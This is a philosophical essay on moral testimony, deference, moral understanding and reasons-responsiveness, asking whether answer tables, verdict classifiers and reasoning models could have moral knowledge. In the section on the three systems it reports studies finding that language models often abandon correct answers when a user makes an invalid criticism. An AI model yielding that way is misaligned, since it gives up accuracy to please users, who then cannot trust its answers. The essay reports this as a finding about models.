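A weaker version of the complaint is that moral knowledge from testimony is possible but rare, because it is hard to tell whose moral judgement is reliable. McGrath's complaint that morality offers no independent check was about testing would-be experts on controversial questions. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) replies that nobody could pick a doctor that way either, since medical questions wouldn't be controversial if we could look up the answers. The lack of an independent check also casts as much doubt on my own judgement as on my friend's, so it gives me no reason to prefer mine.

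Sliwa thinks a hearer needs at most some reason to believe that the speaker is reliable about the question at hand. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know their own finances make them want the answer to be yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. The friend can help without being a moral expert because she has no financial stake in the answer.

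Sliwa accepts that testimony fails to give knowledge on controversial questions. If Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a sensible friend says so, she could as easily have asked another sensible friend and come to believe the opposite. The same is true of someone who owns a disputed Monet and believes whichever art expert he happens to ask. McGrath's vegetarian may therefore lack knowledge because the question is controversial rather than because it is moral.

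Deference can look bad when the answer is obvious. Sliwa imagines Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. Sliwa argues that Sam's ignorance is appalling but that, given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, suspects a dilemma. If testimony is unreliable on controversial questions and nobody should need it on uncontroversial ones, it is unclear when relying on it would be acceptable. The wedding example seems to answer this, because its question is neither notoriously controversial nor obvious, and many everyday moral questions are like that.

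Most critics of moral deference accept that it gives knowledge but think the knowledge is flawed. Hills argues that it lacks moral understanding. Howell argues that the moral beliefs Gary gets from an app are disconnected from his character. Gary can learn from the app that he should give to the needy and still feel no concern for them, and his generous acts then reflect his skill at looking things up more than any generosity. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who can't explain her moral views but reliably feels and does the right thing.

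Enoch (2014), an optimist, grants part of this in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. According to Fileva, Enoch thinks that deference seems fishy because we want people to respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, and not only to the fact that it is wrong. But when the stakes are high, as when deciding whether a war is just, getting the answer right matters more. Someone who insists on judging for himself when he knows another person is more likely to be right is putting others at risk.

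In response to all these explanations, Fileva argues that people often rely on intuitions they can't explain, or make moral judgements without much feeling, and nobody thinks they have formed their beliefs improperly. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) makes a similar point about intuition. Fileva's own explanation is political. Western societies expect every adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in government, and someone who always defers isn't doing their share.

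Hills, Howell and Fileva all criticize moral deference, but none of them thinks it rules out knowledge. Their criticisms also concern things that a verdict classifier lacks, since it has no character for its verdicts to bypass and no duty as a citizen to shirk.

### What false testimony can't do

Usually, a source that can give people knowledge can also give them justified false beliefs. For example, someone who reads the wrong departure time on an official timetable is justified in believing it. Harman proposes that true moral testimony, by contrast, can give knowledge even though false moral testimony can never justify a false moral belief.

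Harman wants to explain why we blame people like Carl, a member of a Mafia family who learned from those around him that only loyalty matters. When a shopkeeper refuses to pay protection money, Carl kills him and thinks it was his duty. If Carl's upbringing justified this belief, it would be hard to blame him for acting on it. Harman answers that Carl has plenty of evidence against it. His own pain is evidence that pain is bad, and his own plans for the future are evidence that it matters whether people survive. Given this evidence, what his family told him isn't enough to justify his belief.

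Harman calls the proposal speculative, and it does rely heavily on ordinary experience. A bad upbringing can distort the feelings that are supposed to correct it, for example by making someone feel guilty about being attracted to people of the same sex. Harman replies that people raised in such communities sometimes see the truth on their own, and that false moral teaching usually comes with false factual teaching, such as the claim that one race is less intelligent than another.

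If Harman is right about people, language models may be worse off than people as recipients of testimony. Much of the evidence that Carl ignores comes from life experience, and a model presumably has only descriptions of other people's experiences. A model trained only on the writings of Carl's family would have very little other evidence to check them against. Any true moral beliefs it had would therefore be fragile, because different texts would have produced different beliefs, with nothing else to prevent it.

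### Hearers who can't reason for themselves

Kevin and Gary did not reason their way to their verdicts, but both are able to reason morally, and the first premise of the negative argument requires only that ability. Someone who accepts the premise can therefore agree that Kevin knows he shouldn't fail the student. A counterexample would have to involve a hearer who can't reason morally but still learns that something is wrong.

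The best candidate for moral knowledge from testimony is probably Harman's example of a toddler who sometimes hits her older sister. Her parents tell her that she shouldn't, and after a while she knows it. Harman grants that a toddler sometimes learns this by noticing that her sister cries, with her parents only drawing her attention to it, but it is hard to believe that this is always what happens.

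Like other small children, the toddler can make a few simple inferences about wrongness but can't weigh considerations or derive principles. So her case counts heavily against the premise if moral reasoning requires either of these abilities, but not if simple inferences are enough. Howell's Urkel has no moral intuitions and gets all his starting points from Google Morals, including that causing unnecessary pain is bad, but he reasons from them flawlessly. His deficiency is the reverse of the toddler's, so his case doesn't help here. He may be the nearest human counterpart to the reasoning model, and Howell thinks he has both moral knowledge and understanding.

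Perhaps a hearer must be able to judge whom to trust, as Kevin did when he chose Lois because she was experienced. Epistemologists disagree about whether testimony in general requires this. Reductionists hold that a hearer must have reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists think that one may believe what one is told unless something seems amiss. Howell points out that if we had to know in advance that every source was reliable, we would need another source to tell us so, and so on for ever. People also take directions from strangers. Sliwa compares someone with very poor moral judgement to someone who is severely colour-blind, who can't assess other people's colour vision but does well to rely on it because almost everyone's is better than his.

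A hearer who is bad at choosing sources can still gain knowledge if the people around him are reliable. A toddler can learn from parents she didn't choose, and a developer might similarly choose a model's sources for it. But even a non-reductionist about testimony expects the hearer to notice signs of trouble, such as that the speaker is joking. A verdict classifier can't take such signs into account. A reasoning model can if someone tells it about them, though this is reasoning about evidence and need not be moral reasoning.

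### Whether someone must have reasoned first

Testimony may pass on moral knowledge only if someone earlier in the chain got it some other way, presumably by reasoning. If so, the fact that people learn from testimony doesn't show that moral knowledge can exist without anyone reasoning.

Jennifer Lackey has questioned the view that a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she imagines a schoolteacher who believes in creationism but thinks she ought to teach what the scientific evidence supports. The teacher tells her pupils that human beings evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this, even though the teacher doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Similarly, a teacher who privately thinks there is nothing wrong with cheating strangers might teach from a good ethics syllabus that it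 is wrong, and her pupils could learn this from her.

So the immediate source of a piece of moral knowledge needn't have that knowledge itself. This matters for machines because a text, or the output of another program, might pass on moral knowledge without having any moral beliefs. But the biologists behind the schoolteacher's lesson did know about evolution, so her case doesn't show that testimony can produce knowledge that nobody earlier in the chain had. Lackey supports that claim with the case of Bertha, whose brain surgery has left her with a tendency to mistake deer for horses and a matching tendency to lie. Whenever she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says "deer". Her listeners seem to learn that there was a deer, although nobody before them knew it. Not everyone shares this intuition, and a moral equivalent would require a very odd accident.

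It is also doubtful that the first person in the chain of testimony must have reasoned. On Williamson's account, people can recognise that a poisoning was wrong without inferring it. Erich Matthew Jones (2025) argues in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* that we should take seriously the view that testimony is the only foundational source of justification for moral beliefs. The obvious difficulty is explaining where the first speaker got their justification.

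Suppose, though, that the objection is right and moral knowledge always starts with someone's reasoning. The negative argument would then need a different first premise:

1. A subject has moral knowledge only if it, or someone from whom it got its belief, reasoned morally.
2. Neither this system nor anyone from whom it got its beliefs reasoned morally.
3. So this system has no moral knowledge.

Premise 2 is therefore false, or at least very hard to defend, for all three example systems. A careful author filled in the answer table, people labelled the classifier's training cases, and the reasoning model learned from centuries of moral argument. The bucket analogy would show that a machine's moral knowledge is second-hand, but much human moral knowledge is too. The answer table still lacks moral knowledge, but only because it has no beliefs.

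### Whether training is like being told

Howell defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing the same thing. Kevin's belief fits this definition, but it is much less clear that anything in a language model fits it.

Pretraining text contains abolitionist pamphlets and defences of slavery, as well as novels in which murderers explain themselves. The network learns to predict all of it, whoever wrote it and whether or not it is true. It can become good at predicting both sides of the slavery debate without accepting either. It most directly learns what different people say and in what circumstances, which is not much like believing something on someone's word.

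It would be too quick, however, to object merely that no single speaker is responsible. Hardly anyone can say who taught them that cruelty is wrong. They heard it from many people, along with some claims that conflicted with it. Conflict between sources doesn't have to be fatal either, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If *n* people (an odd number) judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

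P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people out of *n*. With 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

So a learner could get highly reliable moral beliefs from a lot of conflicting testimony, but only on questions where people tend to be right and don't just copy each other. Writers often copy each other, and a shared prejudice can push *p* well below one half. Sliwa's point about controversy divides moral questions in much the same way. Almost any sensible selection of writers would agree that Anna may stop for the cyclist, whereas a model's answer about eating meat may depend on which texts and raters its developers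 happened to use.

The later stages of training are somewhat more like testimony. The example answers in instruction tuning are at least meant to be correct. Raters only show which answers they prefer, but their feedback may still count as testimony. McGrath counts it as deference if I ask whether eating meat is wrong, you pull a face, and I adopt the view your face conveys.

But I have to take your face as a sign of what you think, whereas a network in training doesn't seem to take a rater's preference as a sign of anything. The algorithm changes the network's weights, and the network then gives different answers. This process is closer to what the surgeon did to Truetemp than to what Lois did for Kevin. If a model gets moral knowledge this way, it is probably because the process is reliable, and calling the process testimony adds little.

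Whether a model is deferring also depends on what sustains its verdicts after training. In Howell's account, someone who asks for advice and then comes to see the reasons for it is no longer deferring, even though the advice prompted the belief. Human writing is full of reasons as well as verdicts, and Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, defend the view that testimony can pass on reasons. If training has made a model's verdicts depend on injuries and promises, the model isn't deferring to its raters when it judges Anna's case, just as an adult who now sees why hitting is wrong is no longer deferring to her parents.

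A model can receive testimony in a more ordinary way through its prompt. Suppose Kevin pastes Lois's email into a conversation with a reasoning model and asks it to draft a letter to the student. The model now has a claim from a particular speaker, along with some information about how much she is likely to know. It can use the claim in the letter, or question it if Kevin adds that Lois is the student's aunt. If the model has beliefs, its belief that failing the student would be wrong could rest on Lois's word much as Kevin's does, though it might last only as long as the conversation. The model would also need to be reasonably discriminating about whom it believes. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested did not meet this condition, because it often sided with whoever was telling the story.

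## Moral understanding and knowing why

If a colleague asked Kevin why it would be wrong to fail the student, he could only say that Lois thought so. He knows *that* it would be wrong but not *why*. Lois could tell him that the student's trouble at home explains the missing paper and that failing her would punish her for that trouble. Kevin would then know why, but many philosophers think he still might not *understand* why, and that such understanding requires some ability to reason morally. The divided view adds roughly this claim to the minimal view.

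### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gave the best-known account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason why it is true. In Anna's case, *p* could be that it would be wrong to walk on, and *q* that the stranger is bleeding badly and Anna can help at little cost. To understand why *p*, according to Hills, Anna must be able to:

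1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probably true;
4. draw the right conclusion *p′* about a similar case from its slightly different facts *q′*;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when she starts from *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when she starts from *p′*.

The similar case might be the one where the stranger has a grazed knee and the friend needs a lift to hospital. Hills thinks each ability is necessary. She suspects that together they are sufficient, as long as *p* is true and *q* is the reason, but allows that understanding might take something more.

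Her example of someone who falls short is Eleanor, whose friend Mary has thought about vegetarianism for a long time. Assuming that Mary is right, and that the question isn't too controversial for testimony to settle, Eleanor can at best know that eating meat is wrong if that is all Mary tells her. If Mary adds that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel to animals, Eleanor can also know why. But she still doesn't know what to think about eating fish, or animals that a farmer has treated well. She lacks the fourth ability and probably the sixth, and the only explanation she can give is the one Mary gave her.

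Mary can't solve this just by adding more sentences, because testimony doesn't pass on abilities. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce 2019) quotes Hills's later remark that understanding "does not allow for a substantial division of epistemic labour".

Hills also thinks that someone can understand why a moral claim is true without knowing that it is true. In her example, a school hands out very inaccurate history books, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills holds that the pupil understands why he was evil but doesn't know that he was, because she got the accurate book by luck. If Hills is right, a language model whose developers picked sound training texts by chance might understand why an act is wrong without knowing that it is wrong.

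Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, disagrees. Someone who looks at an apple-shaped box with a real apple hidden inside uses her eyesight to form the true belief that there is an apple in front of her, but she doesn't see the apple. Likewise, Sliwa argues, the pupil uses her capacity for moral understanding but doesn't understand why Stalin was evil. It also sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why he was." Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also denies that luck can undermine knowledge without undermining understanding.

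Hills has since argued, in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), that moral judgement aims at understanding rather than knowledge. In her example, if someone says that a one per cent rise in sales tax would bring in a certain sum, it makes sense to check that she knows about tax and then believe her. If the same person says that the rise would be morally wrong, Hills thinks one should ask for her reasons and make up one's own mind, provided one can judge the matter properly. In Hills's view, moral judgements represent the world as ordinary beliefs do, but ordinary beliefs aim at knowledge and so should respond to good testimony. A reliable verdict classifier might then have moral knowledge but lack the understanding that moral judgement aims at.

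### Sliwa's alternative

Sliwa distinguishes the *capacity* of moral understanding, which is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, from *instances* of it, which are cases of knowing enough about why a particular act is right or wrong. Colour vision differs from seeing that an apple is red in the same way. On her account, moral understanding involves no further mental state of "grasping".

On this account, Mary understands more than Eleanor because she knows more. Sliwa measures knowledge by the possibilities a person can tell apart, not by the number of sentences they accept. Mary can distinguish between crowded stalls, bad feed and frightening slaughterhouses, and she knows which of these occur. Eleanor knows only that some sort of cruelty goes on, so she can't answer the question about fish. How much knowledge understanding requires depends on the context. A layperson can say at a dinner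 party that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but would hesitate to say so at a conference of lung specialists.

People can acquire this knowledge without reasoning. George Orwell described watching a condemned man in Burma step aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and suddenly seeing how wrong it was to cut a life short. Sliwa thinks Orwell came to understand this through something like perception. Testimony can also provide it. In one example, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and doesn't know whether to say so. He sees what counts for and against speaking but not how to weigh it, until someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being matters more than the risk of hurt feelings. Sliwa holds that Samir now understands why he should speak, even though someone else did the weighing.

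Croce objects that a hearer could gain any amount of knowledge in this way and still not understand. Suppose an ethicist tells a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing, then says why every rival explanation fails. The student might believe all of it without seeing how copying a person's words can be theft when that person still has them. Similarly, a patient can know from her doctor why acid reflux makes asthma worse without understanding the mechanism.

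Sliwa answers that believing what an expert says isn't always enough to know what the expert knows. If Sara has never thought about disability and someone tells her that a remark was "ableist", she may learn only that the sentence is true and that the remark was bad in some way. Similarly, the student might have learned only that the ethicist's sentences are true. This seems right, but it brings Sliwa closer to Hills. If the student doesn't know what the ethicist knows until he sees the connection between copying and theft, then seeing connections is part of the knowledge Sliwa requires, and it looks a lot like grasping.

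### Wise but inarticulate

The two accounts still differ on whether someone who understands must be able to explain. Sliwa imagines Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation she meets because she responds to what matters in it. When people ask for her reasons, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. She may also be bad at abstract cases.

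On Hills's account, Julie may know what is right but doesn't understand why, since she can hardly explain anything, whereas Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding might be expected to be able to advise others, and Sliwa argues that Julie can. When a friend asks her how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, Julie asks questions that draw attention to things the friend had missed. Sliwa adds that the opposite failing is common, since some philosophers reason very well about fairness but overlook sexism right in front of them.

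Julie's case is stronger evidence against requiring eloquence than against requiring reasons. "It would be unkind" is an explanation, if a thin one, and to ask good questions she must have some idea which facts bear on the answer. Since the abilities Hills describes come in degrees, Hills could credit Julie with a modest amount of understanding. Many people would want to credit her with a great deal, which is harder to reconcile with Hills's account.

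If Sliwa is right, the divided view is hard to defend, because a system able to acquire moral knowledge has the capacity of moral understanding by definition. But Sliwa says that this capacity necessarily involves an ability to respond to moral evidence, and that the resulting knowledge must be available to guide what the subject does. Even learning from testimony takes some moral competence, since the hearer has to recognise good sense and sincerity in an adviser. Sliwa's account therefore fits the responsiveness view best of the four positions. It may also require some reasoning, since Sliwa thinks that only careful reflection can settle certain new and difficult questions, such as how many refugees a community should accept, and Semler doubts that Sliwa would attribute moral understanding to a being that couldn't reason morally at all.

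### Credit for doing the right thing

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Philosophers say his act lacks *moral worth*, but they disagree about what an act needs in order to have it.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), hold that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Anna deserves credit if she stops because the man is bleeding, but not if she stops because someone is filming. She can deserve credit without thinking about whether stopping is right. Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity.

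Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds instead that a morally worthy act must come from both a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the act is right. On this view, Huck deserves credit only if he knows that helping Jim is right, whatever he tells himself. Gary, who consults Google Morals because he wants to act well, seems to meet both conditions. On Arpaly and Markovits's view, he doesn't deserve credit if the app's verdict is all that moves him. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath and Hills have also argued that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

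Suppose a verdict classifier controls a delivery robot. The robot comes across the injured cyclist, the classifier labels driving on as "wrong", and the robot stops and calls an ambulance. Arpaly and Markovits would give the robot no credit if the label depended on a word that tends to go with blame. If it depended on the injury, there is at least a case for credit, though they would also want the injury to be the robot's own motive for stopping. On Sliwa's view, the robot might conceivably know that driving on is wrong, but to deserve credit it would also need a concern to do what is right, and nothing in a classifier looks like such a concern.

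The verdict could still be knowledge. Kant's shopkeeper may know that he ought to charge fair prices, and he would know it even if he never acted on it. Moral worth depends on why someone acts, so a system could have a great deal of moral knowledge and deserve no credit. People who deny that a classifier knows right from wrong may partly be noticing that it deserves no praise.

### The three systems

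The table below checks the three example systems against Hills's list, again using Anna's case. It covers only what the systems can produce, and Hills may require more than that.

| Ability | Answer table | Verdict classifier | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | No | No | Can restate it and apply it to the case |
| 2. Explain in its own words | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Get from the reason to the verdict | Returns a stored verdict if the case is listed | Gives the verdict, perhaps because of the injury | Yes |
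| 4. Judge a similar case | Only if it has a line for that case | Sometimes | Often |
| 5. Explain the verdict | Only if its author stored an explanation | No | Yes, though perhaps too readily |
| 6. Explain the verdict on the similar case | Only if its author stored that one too | No | Yes, with the same reservation |

Writing "because the stranger could die" beside the verdict on Anna would give the answer table something like the fifth ability, but the table would still fail on any unlisted case. Block's vast imaginary table is a harder problem because it stores a reply to every possible request for an explanation. It could produce the right output for all six abilities, and most people would still say that only its author understood anything. So either the six abilities aren't sufficient for understanding, or having an ability takes more than producing the right outputs. Hills would presumably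 say the latter, since the table looks up conclusions instead of drawing them.

The classifier has at most the third and fourth abilities. Engineers can often work out which words in a description most influenced its output, but that explanation comes from the engineers rather than the classifier. Someone who agrees with Sliwa about Julie might call the classifier a very limited Julie. That comparison is generous even if the classifier's verdicts do depend on injuries and promises, because Julie notices things that nobody has described to her and can point them out to other people.

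In the reasoning model, the fifth ability needs the most careful assessment. If a user asks why it would be wrong for Anna to stop and help, the model should reply that it wouldn't be wrong. A model that instead fluently explains why it would be wrong is good at finding reasons for whatever claim it is given, but Hills requires the *right* explanation. The second ability depends on whether the model can fit the explanations it learned from other people to the facts of a new case.

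In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler applied Hills's list to language models and concluded that their apparent understanding was superficial, especially for the last three abilities. One study Semler cites found that models often gave up correct answers when a user made an invalid criticism. This counts against the first ability too, since following an explanation includes noticing when it fails. Another found that accuracy at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer. But most of this evidence isn't about morality, and all of it concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Semler also argued that models fail Sliwa's test, based partly on their poor results on ETHICS. That argument is weaker now that Llama 3.3 has scored highly on ETHICS.

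### What might still be missing

Even if a reasoning model passed every test of Hills's abilities, on new cases as well as familiar ones, its verdicts might not come from the reasons it gave. It would then lack the third ability, which is to reach the verdict *from* the reason. The model would therefore fail to meet Hills's conditions, so the case wouldn't show that the conditions are incomplete.

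A more serious possibility is that the model can explain what is wrong with an act without treating the explanation as a reason to do anything. A landlord might explain clearly why it is wrong to keep a tenant's deposit on a pretext, but give the tenant's loss no weight when deciding whether to keep it. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw argues that the usual accounts are incomplete because they consider only understanding *why* a moral claim is true. Dishaw adds an account of understanding how a fact supports an action, and the landlord seems to lack that understanding.

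Artificial systems might also lack independence. Hills says that a virtuous person is her own moral compass, rather than merely having access to one, and Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, treats this independence as a second component of moral understanding. A model that gives up its verdicts whenever a user objects doesn't have it. But independence can't require having learned nothing from others, because then no human would have it.

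The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a competent moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler also describes a being that feels nothing but has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler asks what the being's understanding lacks because it has no feelings. As Semler admits, most such examples involve conscious people who lack only some particular experience, so the examples don't show that someone with no experience at all could understand morality.

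Sliwa's account suggests that the answer depends on the kind of wrong. Part of what makes some acts wrong is how the victim experiences them, and Sliwa thinks that people can't fully appreciate the shame of someone who has survived a sexual assault, for example, unless they have been through something similar. Such experience seems much less necessary in Anna's case, where it is probably enough to know that the man could die and badly wants to live. A machine with no experiences might therefore understand quite well why it is wrong to leave him bleeding, but much less well why it would be wrong to humiliate him.

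## Responding to moral reasons without deliberating

Julie can hardly explain her moral views, but what she does varies with what matters in each situation. According to the responsiveness view, moral knowledge requires this kind of sensitivity, and a subject can have it without being able to reason morally. The view asks for more than reliability and less than deliberation. A simple argument for it is:

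1. A true belief is knowledge only if it isn't true by accident.
2. What makes an act wrong is its morally relevant features, such as that it would leave someone bleeding.
3. If a verdict of "wrong" in no way depends on those features, it is true by accident.
4. So someone knows that an act is wrong only if the verdict depends on the features that make it wrong.

Kevin has no idea what makes it wrong to fail his student, but his verdict depends indirectly on those features, because Lois would presumably have answered differently if the student had simply been lazy. If indirect dependence counts, Premise 3 doesn't rule out testimony, despite appearances, and the responsiveness view can accept that Kevin knows. But a careful author's answer table depends on the same features in the same indirect way, so defenders of the view have to exclude the table on other grounds, such as its lack of beliefs.

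### Recognising a reason and acting on it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), split responsiveness to reasons into two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise facts as reasons for or against doing something, and *reactivity* is the ability to choose and act on those reasons. Their account of when people are responsible for what they do requires much more receptivity than reactivity.

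*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the two requirements. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She is receptive enough if, thinking in the same way, she would recognise sufficient reasons not to buy it in a range of other situations that form an understandable pattern. She would fail this test if she saw that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was. She is reactive enough if, in at least one possible situation, she would recognise such a reason and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza thought one situation was enough because, in their view, a person who can react to one reason can react to all of them.

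*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) describes someone who is better at recognizing reasons than at acting on them. Marcia has promised to collect a friend from the airport, but she is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. She sees clearly that her promise is a reason to go. She would probably get up if the flat were on fire or if someone offered her a million dollars, so she has some reactivity, though less than most people.

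Marcia knows that she ought to go to the airport. Her case suggests that moral knowledge requires receptivity to moral reasons (the ability to recognize them) but very little reactivity (the ability to act on them), though motivational internalists will insist that it requires some. If it requires very little, a verdict classifier's inability to act on its verdicts is no reason to deny that it has moral knowledge.

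Todd and Tognazzini's own example makes receptivity harder to establish. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His general pattern of recognition is good, so Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to holding him responsible when he slaps you, which seems unfair. Todd and Tognazzini consider one possible repair, which is to require receptivity to the reason actually present.

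An account of moral knowledge seems to need the same correction. A classifier might respond to injuries in general but ignore them when the victim is a prisoner. Its good overall record would then be no evidence that it knows it is wrong to leave a prisoner bleeding. Conversely, a system might need to respond to only a few moral reasons to know a particular moral fact. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that a moral agent must respond to roughly as broad a range of moral reasons as a typical human does. But a toddler who sees only that hitting hurts could know that hitting is wrong long before she meets that standard.

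Psychopathy may complicate the distinction further. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that the behaviour of psychopathic people suggests receptivity and reactivity each consist of at least two separate systems. If so, someone could be quick to recognise one kind of reason but slow to recognise another.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, everyone Huck knows regards helping Jim escape as stealing from Jim's owner, and Huck has never questioned this view. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the perfect opportunity, he finds that he can't, and he attributes this to weakness.

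*Moral Worth* (Arpaly 2002) argues that Huck is responding to a moral reason. On this reading, Huck has spent days talking to Jim and has noticed, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and the same superstitions. This makes him reluctant to betray Jim, but he doesn't believe, even at the back of his mind, that he is doing right. Jonathan Bennett had instead read Huck as acting from mere sympathy, against his own (bad) moral principles.

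If Arpaly is right, someone can deliberate badly and still respond well to moral reasons. However, Huckleberry Finn, as she reads him, doesn't *know* that he ought to protect Jim, because he believes the opposite, and she describes him as a good boy with imperfect knowledge. Responding to moral reasons is therefore not enough for moral knowledge, which also requires reaching the correct verdict about what one ought to do.

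Ron, another of Arpaly's characters, reaches the right verdict without responding to the moral reasons for it. He is an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. He would love to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His belief that killing her would be wrong is true, but he holds it because of her ethnicity, which has nothing to do with why it would be wrong. Few people would say that Ron knows it would be wrong. This supports premise 3, although a reliabilist can also explain why Ron lacks knowledge, since his way of judging would permit the murder of most people on earth.

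Huck may not be a real example of someone responding to moral reasons without knowing it. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, calls the condition Arpaly describes *moral blindsight*, after patients who can react to objects they say they can't see. When Twain later performed the episode on a reading tour, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is torn between two moral views and has no settled belief that he ought to betray Jim. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had offered Oskar Schindler as a similar case, but Holton argues that the real Schindler knew very well why he was saving people.

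Holton doesn't think moral blindsight is impossible. Zoë Johnson King had argued that someone who has no idea she is doing a certain kind of thing does it only by accident. Holton's counterexample is riding a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right. Most cyclists have no idea they do this, but it isn't an accident, because they learned to do it and do it whenever they need to.

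Holton expects moral blindsight to be rare for two reasons. People like to think well of themselves, so they tend to notice their good motives. And sympathy usually makes people believe they ought to help, much as seeing something usually makes them believe it is there. Both reasons are about human psychology. A classifier has no self-image to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no sympathy. So even if Holton is right about people, a machine might still respond to moral reasons without being aware of it.

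### Goodness without words

It is less controversial that people respond to reasons they can't describe. The title of Cullity's *Stupid Goodness* comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where the sight of Eve's innocence leaves Satan speechless and briefly "stupidly good". People recognise faces far better than they can describe them, and a tactful person can find the remark that ends an awkward silence without knowing why it works. The painter J. M. W. Turner knew exactly which changes a picture needed but was famously bad at talking about his work. Cullity thinks the same happens in morality. A child told that one spiteful act is wrong may recognise others before she has a word for spite.

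Critics reply that reacting to something that is in fact a reason isn't yet responding to it *as* a reason. Cullity answers with an account that sets three conditions:

- *Sensitivity*: the person is sensitive, directly or through someone else, to the feature that gives the reason.
- *Attribution*: because of this sensitivity, the situation seems to her to be one in which there is a reason to respond in a certain way. She needn't believe that there is, or be able to say what it is.
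- *Guidance*: these two states cause her response in the right way, so that she would adjust what she does to make sure that it is a response of that kind.

The second condition excludes someone who sees that you are ill, takes this as a chance to poison you, and gives you the cure by mistake. Your illness led him to save your life, but he never saw it as a reason to save you. The third excludes a nephew who sees an assassin threatening his uncle and shakes so badly at the thought of having to save his uncle that he loses control of his car and runs the assassin over. If the assassin had been standing a yard to the left, the nephew would not have steered towards him.

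Cullity thinks inarticulate goodness has limits. If I block your driveway in an emergency, I owe you an explanation, and not even thinking to give one is disrespectful. There is also an epistemic limit. A good person who loses an argument to someone cleverer may be right to stick to her view. But psychologists have found that irrelevant factors often influence moral judgements, and someone who can't say what she is responding to has trouble ruling this out in her own case. In Sosa's terms, she may have animal knowledge that an act is wrong but comparatively little reflective knowledge.

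### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known experiment on people who can't justify their moral verdicts is by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000), who never published it in a journal. They interviewed 30 people about several stories. In one, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. The interviewer challenged every reason people gave for condemning them. If someone mentioned birth defects, for instance, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. At the start, 20 per cent said that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Many of the others kept their verdict while admitting they couldn't explain it. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, and Haidt took it as evidence that moral judgements mostly come from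 quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offered a simpler explanation, that people didn't believe the story. Participants in their three studies tended to doubt that the siblings' act was harmless, and an interviewer doesn't refute a reason by dismissing it. The researchers then excluded everyone who thought that the act might do harm or that it violated a moral norm that needed no further justification. Of the 14 people left, three disapproved of the siblings, and only one persisted in disapproving without a reason.

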